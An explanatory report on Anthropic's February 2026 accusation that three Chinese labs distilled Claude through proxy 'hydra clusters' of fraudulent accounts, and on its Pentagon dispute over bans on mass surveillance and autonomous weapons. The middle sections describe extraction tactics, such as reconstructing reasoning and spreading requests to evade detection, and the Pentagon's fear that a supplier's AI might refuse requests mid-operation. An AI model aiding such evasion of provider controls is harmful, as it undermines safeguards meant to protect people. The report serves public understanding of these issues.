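# Anthropic's distillation accusation and its Pentagon dispute in February 2026

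## What happened in the last week of February 2026?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and, with the right tools, carry out tasks by itself. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. That same week, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the military's use of the model. The accusation and the news that the defense secretary had summoned Anthropic's chief executive both came out on Monday 23 February.

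### The company and its military customer

Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026), an Associated Press report. By late February 2026 the company was valued at $380 billion, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Amodei often writes and speaks about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic markets itself as the lab that puts safety first.

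Anthropic had nonetheless gone further into military work than its rivals. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates its support for the armed forces to June 2024 and calls the company the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. When Anthropic later sued the government, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude somewhat later, in November 2024, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. From March 2025 the military also had its own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions and the ability to analyze documents marked "Top Secret".

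The contract at the center of the dispute dates from July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to several leading American AI companies. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By February 2026, the military was using ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in unclassified settings, but Claude was the only model it used in classified ones.

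The customer is the Department of Defense, its name in statute, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Pete Hegseth heads it, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, handled the talks with Anthropic. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two red lines, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no human involved. Michael and Amodei had been trading emails and draft contract language over these red lines since early December.

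The Pentagon's most serious threat was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress created that power in 2010 to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Once the secretary designates a supplier, the department can exclude its products from national security systems, including those built into another contractor's work. The government had never applied the label to an American company.

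### Distillation and export controls

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the other model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The quarrel is about distilling another company's model without permission, which Google and Anthropic both treat as a breach of their terms of service.

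US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips and related technology to China. They are meant to preserve an American lead in AI, chiefly by restricting the computing power Chinese labs can get. Fox News noted in its report on Anthropic's accusation that the controls have mostly covered chips and direct transfers of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A lab that distills a model doesn't need its weights, because it can train its own model on the answers that any customer can request.

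### The run-up, 12 to 15 February

On Thursday 12 February, before Anthropic made its accusation, OpenAI sent a memo complaining about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, the congressional panel that deals with US competition with the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek is a lab in the Chinese city of Hangzhou whose R1 model had shaken financial markets early in 2025. According to a Reuters story carried by The News International, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically.

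OpenAI called this part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, adds that OpenAI described unauthorized resellers of its services as another means of access. Congress therefore had the main elements of Anthropic's accusation (DeepSeek, disguised access and resellers) eleven days before Anthropic published it.

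Google published its own warning the same Thursday. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only in summary. The researchers judged that the campaign aimed to reproduce that reasoning ability in languages other than English, and said Google's systems had caught it in real time. They named no lab. Fox News later wrote that Google had blamed "state-aligned actors" as well as private companies, but the report attributes the distillation attempts to companies and researchers around the world. It links government-backed hackers to other kinds of misuse.

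That same day, Amodei gave The New York Times an interview about AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subject of the Pentagon dispute.

The dispute sharpened on Sunday 15 February, when Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quoted a senior administration official as saying that the Pentagon was considering ending the relationship and that "everything's on the table". The military had used Claude through Palantir in the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The official complained that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this. The official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, since the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work.

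### 23 and 24 February

On Monday 23 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that Hegseth had summoned Amodei to the Pentagon for the following morning. "This is not a friendly meeting," a senior defense official told the site. In the same story, a defense official said that Hegseth would effectively be presenting Amodei with an ultimatum. The Pentagon had already threatened the supply chain designation by then, but nobody had yet reported a deadline. Reuters' *US Defense Secretary Hegseth summons Anthropic CEO for tough talks* (2026) relayed the summons the same day.

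Anthropic published its disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that same Monday. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had got around this by using proxy services, which are resellers that give customers access through accounts the reseller controls. Anthropic presented the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on chips. Fox News reported the story first and ended its article with the upcoming meeting between Hegseth and Amodei, so some readers probably learned of both episodes from the same article.

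Hegseth and Amodei met on Tuesday 24 February. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth brought Michael and other senior staff, including his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and the department's top lawyer. Amodei came with Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. One official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", but another source said it stayed cordial and nobody raised their voice.

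Hegseth's statements are better established, because Heck later described them under oath and the government did not dispute her account. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. (Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) gives the deadline as 5:01.) If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies.

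Hegseth also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Congress passed this law in 1950 to raise production for the Korean War, and one part lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more vaccines and ventilators.

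Hegseth issued his ultimatum on Tuesday, February 24, the day after Anthropic published its accusation. Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026), an NPR story, likewise places the threat in Tuesday's meeting. Many summaries of the week merge this demand with the summons of the 23rd. The confusion is understandable, because on Monday officials were already predicting an ultimatum. When Anthropic published its accusation, it faced a tense meeting and a standing threat, but not yet a Friday deadline.

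### 26 to 28 February

Amodei (2026) responded publicly on Thursday 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. In a separate statement that day, Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract wording looked like a compromise but would have let the department set the safeguards aside at will.

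On Friday, officials from the Pentagon and the State Department spent hours attacking Anthropic on social media. At 3:47 p.m., President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with it. The post came about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

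Hegseth followed with a post on X shortly after the deadline passed on Friday. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and said he was directing his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal letter, dated 3 March, on 4 March, but agencies acted before it arrived. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that Friday, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude.

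Anthropic replied that evening that it would challenge any designation in court. It also said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet contacted it directly about where the negotiations stood.

Anthropic's rivals split over the dispute. Musk sided with the administration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticized the Pentagon's threats in a television interview and said he mostly trusted Anthropic. Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. DW quoted Altman as saying that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force.

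The next day, Saturday 28 February, the United States and Israel launched a major attack on Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the operation to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. Hours before the attack, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but the military had built it so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months.

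By that weekend, Anthropic had warned that Chinese labs were endangering American security, and the defense secretary had made a similar claim about Anthropic. Did Anthropic time its accusation against the labs with the Pentagon in mind, and how did Washington and Beijing view it afterwards?

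## What did Anthropic accuse the three Chinese labs of, and how strong is the evidence?

Anthropic made a fairly strong case that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used Claude on a large scale, though outsiders can check very little of the evidence. Its case that the labs owed much of their progress to Claude is considerably weaker, and its policy arguments rely on that claim.

### The three campaigns

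Anthropic's post listed DeepSeek first, although it had used Claude the least of the three labs, with a little over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek's accounts sent Claude many kinds of reasoning problems and had it grade answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects.

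Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It targeted Claude's ability to carry out long tasks with tools, write code, analyze data, interpret images and operate a computer through its screen. Later in the campaign, it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, nearly all about coding agents and coordinating tools. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

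### Access through resellers

According to Anthropic, the proxy services that the labs used run what it calls "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts spread across Anthropic's own API (which lets software send requests) and other companies' cloud platforms. If Anthropic bans one account, the service opens another. The services most often exploited the sign-up routes for students and teachers, security researchers and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all of these.

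One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes the labs' traffic harder to spot and to count. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, pointed out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that a reseller's presence doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. Anthropic has not explained how it separated a lab's requests from everyone else's.

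### What the numbers amount to

The three totals add up to about 16.55 million exchanges, or roughly 690 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Over two months, the average account would have sent 11 or 12 requests a day, which an ordinary office worker might send in a morning. A typical account's volume would therefore not have looked suspicious, so Anthropic had to look for coordination between accounts. Moonshot's accounts were much busier than the average, though. It used only "hundreds" of them, which works out at 3,400 exchanges or more for each.

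The number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is a better measure of what a lab could learn. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies his assumption to each lab.

| Lab | Exchanges | Share of total | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
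|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 20.5% | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | 130 billion | 325 billion |

These figures depend on the assumed number of tokens per exchange, and Anthropic didn't define an "exchange". A step in a long coding session can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but much of that is input from files rather than Claude's output. A graded answer might take a few hundred. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total for all three labs falls from between 165 and 414 billion tokens to about 17 billion.

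Even the high figure is far too small to train a model from scratch, since the first stage of training uses trillions of tokens. But it is plenty for fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that already has broad knowledge and train it on examples of the behavior they want. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought that ten times as much would be reasonable. A lab with the data MiniMax collected from Claude could plausibly teach its model how to break a programming job into steps, when to call a tool and how to recover from an error, but it could not expect to transfer the rest of Claude's knowledge.

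Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's share as negligible and guessed that a small team had collected it without much of the company knowing. He is probably right that it would have little effect on a flagship model, but a small dataset can make a large difference in a narrow area. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had distilled its own R1 model into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude come to nearly a fifth of that number.

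### Who sent the requests, and what for

Anthropic had to show that the requests came from these labs and that the labs wanted the answers for training. Its evidence for the first is stronger. Anthropic says it identified the labs through IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronized patterns, and Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at the lab. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata, infrastructure, and the timing of the campaign, which fit the lab's public product roadmap.

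Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in all three attributions. A link to particular employees is specific enough to be risky to invent, because the lab could embarrass Anthropic by disproving it. But although Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", it only described the evidence and released no logs, addresses or lists of accounts. The one prompt in the post, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, approximates those the labs used. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the details, since the labs would have learned from them what to change. It did share technical indicators privately with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

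No court had examined the evidence either. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit by the day after its accusation, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026), a report in Fortune. In October, SCSP still labeled the totals "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts".

The purpose of the requests is harder to establish. API traffic cannot easily reveal whether someone intends to train a model on the answers, a problem covered in the notes to a discussion that Lambert and the AI author Sebastian Raschka joined for Latent Space, an AI newsletter. Anthropic inferred the intention from patterns such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill. Few innocent uses look like that, and it is even harder to think of an everyday reason to ask Claude to reconstruct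 its reasoning behind thousands of finished answers.

The case against MiniMax is less clear, even though it accounted for most of the exchanges. Many programmers pay for Claude because it is good at coding and using tools, and MiniMax's own engineers may have used it for their daily work. Anthropic stressed that MiniMax switched to a new model within 24 hours, but many paying customers also do that when a better model comes out. The fit with MiniMax's roadmap is stronger evidence. Most of the 13 million exchanges may well have been used for training, but outsiders cannot tell how many were.

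NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published on 8 September, gave Anthropic's accusation some official support. The three American agencies named all three labs among six Chinese companies they accused of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also accused DeepSeek of running campaigns to train its R1 and V3 models, so Anthropic may have counted only a small part of what DeepSeek did. According to RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026), a risk consultancy's brief, the most serious charges were against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, with less against MiniMax. Anthropic's volumes would suggest nearly the opposite order. The advisory makes it more likely that Anthropic named the right companies, but it isn't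 fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic had given its findings to the government in February and the agencies may have drawn on them.

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies said that Beijing ordered the campaigns. Klein told Fox News that Anthropic had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government, though resellers of American models operate openly in China. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* observed, knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and the agencies called even that knowledge only likely.

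### How much distillation helps

Klein called the labs' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. This is unsurprising, because measuring the gains directly would require training the same model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once without, and only the labs could do that.

Lambert's analysis in Interconnects explains why "distillation" is an imprecise term here. In its original technical sense, a smaller model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. Claude's customers see only the text, so the labs could only do something closer to what researchers usually call training on synthetic data. Lambert thinks this can bring large gains in a skill for which a lab has no training setup of its own, and that the data from Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns could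 "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. But he doubts that the practice was a crucial factor in how good the Chinese models are.

His main reason is that a model in reinforcement learning has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes up most of the computing power. Claude's answers can't replace them. Klein had told Fox News that distillation lets a lab "extract" the capabilities that come from reinforcement learning. The two claims can be reconciled, because a model trained to imitate Claude starts from a better place, but its developer still has to run reinforcement learning to improve it further. Claude could also help with that process by grading the model's attempts, which is how Anthropic said DeepSeek used it. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had done this in a live training run, because its access was spread over too many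 accounts.

A researcher at the AI company Zyphra went further in the essay *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (June 2026). The essay grants that training a model on text from leading models gives it an easy head start in reasoning, but argues that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek had already trained one version of R1 without that head start, and it worked, though less efficiently. If Chinese labs lost access to American models, the author expects that they could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American labs already pay experts to do. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so the author has an interest in the matter, but that doesn't affect the point about R1.

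In April, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, roughly the position of the smaller Chinese labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and another Chinese lab, Zhipu AI, combined. From patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The savings varied enormously between tests. One very small model trained on R1's outputs scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8% against R1's 71.5%. Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill like competition mathematics to a small model much better than it transfers broad knowledge.

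Experiments published later in 2026 show a similar unevenness. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model from Meta on worked solutions by commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's solutions raised its score on grade-school word problems from under 1% to 53.6%, while a copy trained only on questions and final answers reached 3.4%. On the harder MATH problems, the model trained on Claude's solutions scored 16.3%, only five points more than with questions and answers alone. The near-zero starting score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format before this training, so some of the gain on the word problems probably came from learning the format. The paper also found that summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full reasoning but generally more than bare answers, which helps explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot sought Claude's reasoning.

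Two other papers examined on-policy distillation, in which the student makes its own attempts and the teacher scores them token by token. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), this raised the share of problems that small models solved on a single attempt, but it hardly changed which problems they could solve at all. In all 27 comparisons, the trained student solved fewer problems in one attempt than the untrained student could solve in many. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two strong teachers lowered the student's score on code, which supports Lambert's warning that a stronger teacher can make a student worse. Training the student first on 1,110 of one teacher's solutions brought no clear improvement when that teacher then scored the student's full attempts, though feedback on the final answer alone did help more of the student's programs compile.

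These results apply only loosely to the February campaigns. The student models were far smaller than a Kimi or DeepSeek model, and an outsider can't use Claude to score a student's output token by token because Anthropic doesn't reveal the probabilities. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a lab can produce something like Claude by training a model on millions of Claude's answers.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in the summer that American labs were six to nine months ahead of China and would be about 18 months ahead without distillation. He gave the estimate on a Stanford podcast, Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, but did not show how he got it. The 18-month figure looks high, since Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at seven months and the longest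 at 14. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, said on the same podcast that distillation gave Chinese labs "a leg up", but that they would have very capable models without it. The September advisory called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is a stronger claim than the research supports. As late as 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) treated distillation as an urgent problem but described its influence on Chinese models only as "plausibly significant".

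### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argued that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections its own models have, such as those against helping someone develop a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack. Foreign labs could then pass the unprotected capabilities to armies, intelligence services and police. If the labs also publish the weights, anyone can get those capabilities.

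The claim about lost safeguards is correct but incomplete. Claude's safeguards include trained habits, such as refusing certain requests, and separate systems that monitor its traffic. A lab that collects millions of coding solutions gets very few refusals, and it can't copy the monitoring systems through the API. But a lab that built its model without distillation would also have to add safeguards, and might not bother. Distillation can make a poorly protected model dangerous sooner, but it doesn't cause the lack of protection. How much sooner depends on the same unmeasured gains. Baker said on the podcast that many Chinese models are "highly permissive", whether their weights are open or closed, which suggests that the labs' own choices matter a great deal.

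Anthropic also did not report that any of the three labs had asked Claude about weapons. The closest risk in its account is cyberattacks, because a model that gets better at using tools to write software generally gets better at hacking software too.

The evidence linking the Chinese labs to the Chinese military is uneven. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on distilling leading models, including some on how to avoid detection. Many of the researchers had ties to the People's Liberation Army or the defense industry. This shows that the military is interested in distillation, but not that it obtained Claude's outputs. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek's models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The best evidence of state use therefore concerns DeepSeek, which accounted for under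 1% of the exchanges. This gap in the evidence matters somewhat less for open-weight models, which the military can download without any tie to the lab.

### Does distillation strengthen the case for export controls?

Anthropic argued that distillation gave the United States more reason to keep its export controls on chips. It said the rapid progress of Chinese labs, which some people take as proof that the controls don't work, depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them on a large scale requires advanced chips.

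The claim about chips is easier to test, and it doesn't hold up well for distillation alone. Anthropic and its cloud partners supply the chips that produce Claude's answers, so a lab needs very few of its own to collect them. Training on the answers also takes little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If a similar model trained once on all the answers the three labs collected, at the high estimate of 414 billion tokens, it would take about 9 × 10²² operations. That is roughly 2% of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates R1 took. Lambert described distillation as a way to get around a shortage of chips, and thought it far easier to get into a banned API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors.

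A lab needs chips much more for training the underlying model, running reinforcement learning and serving customers than for the distillation itself. As Chhabra put it, "you can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen". On that view, chip controls still slow Chinese labs down, and distillation makes up for some of the delay. Lambert reached a similar policy conclusion without accepting that distillation is decisive. He thought distillation was almost impossible to stop and that limiting chip sales would achieve far more.

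The phrase "in significant part" is the weak point. Supporters of the controls can say the controls are working if Chinese labs fall behind, and can attribute the labs' progress to distillation if they catch up. Only measuring how much distillation contributes could settle the matter, and Anthropic had no such measurement. SCSP, which shares Anthropic's concern, concedes that it's impossible to distinguish Chinese engineering from copied capability using benchmark scores.

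### The labs' replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it published its story. Many commentators brought up Anthropic's own use of other people's data. Two months later, after the White House had made a broader accusation and the State Department had named the three labs in a cable, Reuters asked the labs for comment. None immediately responded, according to the Reuters story on GMA Network.

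The Chinese government did respond, but mainly to later charges. Over the summer its Commerce Ministry rejected an American claim that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3, and called distillation a widespread practice in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The ministry defended Chinese companies in general and did not rebut Anthropic's specific claims about 24,000 accounts, named researchers and matching roadmaps.

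## What did the Pentagon demand, and why did Anthropic refuse?

Anthropic accepted most of the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It refused two uses, both of which the Pentagon said it had no wish to pursue. The dispute was mostly about who would decide unclear cases and whether the military could rely on a supplier that wanted a say in those decisions.

### The case against a vendor's veto

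In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend).

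A week after the talks collapsed, Emil Michael gave his fullest account of them to the technology publication Pirate Wires (2026). When he took over the department's AI work in August 2025, he read the existing contracts and found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, which are attacks with physical force such as bombs or missiles. Michael said a contract like that belonged with an insurance company. His irritation is understandable, but these terms do less to explain why the talks collapsed, because Anthropic gave up most of them while negotiating.

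Michael objected to the remaining two exceptions on the grounds that nobody can list in advance every case a military will face. In one scenario he put to Anthropic's negotiators, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, and only an AI-guided laser can react fast enough to stop them. Anthropic agreed to an exception for that. Michael then raised other cases until, by his account, he protested that he couldn't "know every exception for a three-million-person department". A senior official told Axios in mid-February that it is often unclear what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the military can't negotiate each use or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

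Michael also made an argument from democracy. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, he told reporters the week before the ultimatum that Congress writes the laws on surveillance, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations. In his view, a company that adds its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" takes a decision away from elected officials. This is probably the Pentagon's best argument. It is weaker against a company that only declines to sell something, since the military can buy from someone else. But in February 2026 no other company's model was running on the classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal would have restricted the military in practice.

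### The missile question

Michael and Anthropic disagreed about how Amodei responded to one of Michael's scenarios, in which hypersonic missiles are heading for the United States and a human can't react in the 90 seconds available. The question was whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would stop Claude from helping. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a Semafor story (Albergotti, 2026), cites people familiar with the administration's side who said Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael later quoted the reply as "just call me every time something happens". Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract language allowed missile defense. Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

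The government's accounts differ slightly. Semafor dated the exchange to early December, while a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, dated it to January and described the weapon as a nuclear missile. But all of the accounts include the phone call, and Amodei may have said something similar about cases the draft didn't cover.

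The two sides were closer on substance than the quarrel suggests. People familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exception for missile defense, and Amodei repeated to Hegseth on 24 February that the military could use Claude to automate it. Michael himself told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was open to automation in Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that would be partly in space. His scenarios therefore show how much he disliked having to ask, but they don't include a defensive use that Anthropic refused.

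### The question to Palantir

Michael called the aftermath of the Maduro raid the real "trigger point". Albergotti (2026) reports in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon.

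On a podcast quoted in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael said he reacted by imagining the next raid and wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request while troops were in danger. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier "without another alternative". He made more serious charges to Pirate Wires, saying that Anthropic had been trying to get classified information and had implied that it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disliked how the military used it.

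Anthropic said it had not discussed the operation with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters", and Axios reported that Amodei repeated the denial to Hegseth in person. That wording does not rule out a technical question that the Palantir executive took badly. In early March, a source told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO*) that Anthropic executives had expressed regret to Pentagon officials over a misunderstanding about the company's role in military action. Amodei told investors the same week that "we've never questioned specific military operations".

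The public evidence of a threat is thin. It consists of officials' later accounts of what one executive inferred from a conversation. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, didn't see why anyone was upset. She told DefenseScoop that a supplier of a new technology that "fails in unpredictable ways" might reasonably ask what the customer is trying to do with it.

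Even if Anthropic's question in that conversation was innocent, the Pentagon could still worry about a supplier's future decisions. Albergotti pointed to reports that Elon Musk had cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian military operation because he feared escalation. He also compared Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but wouldn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it.

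### Why Anthropic kept the two red lines

Anthropic defended its red lines on different grounds. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability, so it might be temporary. Amodei wrote on 26 February that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were not reliable enough to run them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but it had not accepted. The next evening he told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*) that such weapons might also attack the wrong people, and that it wasn't clear who would be responsible.

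Michael answered that the Pentagon already had policies on autonomous weapons. According to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he offered to acknowledge those policies in the contract, along with the federal laws that limit military surveillance of Americans, and invited Anthropic to join the department's AI ethics board. But he would not put a ban in the contract. He said the military had to prepare for what China was doing, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

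Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* noted that the limits on autonomous weapons are the department's own policy, which it can change. A contract that merely acknowledged those limits would give Anthropic little protection if a later secretary loosened them. The Pentagon wanted to be able to change its own policy without a company's permission.

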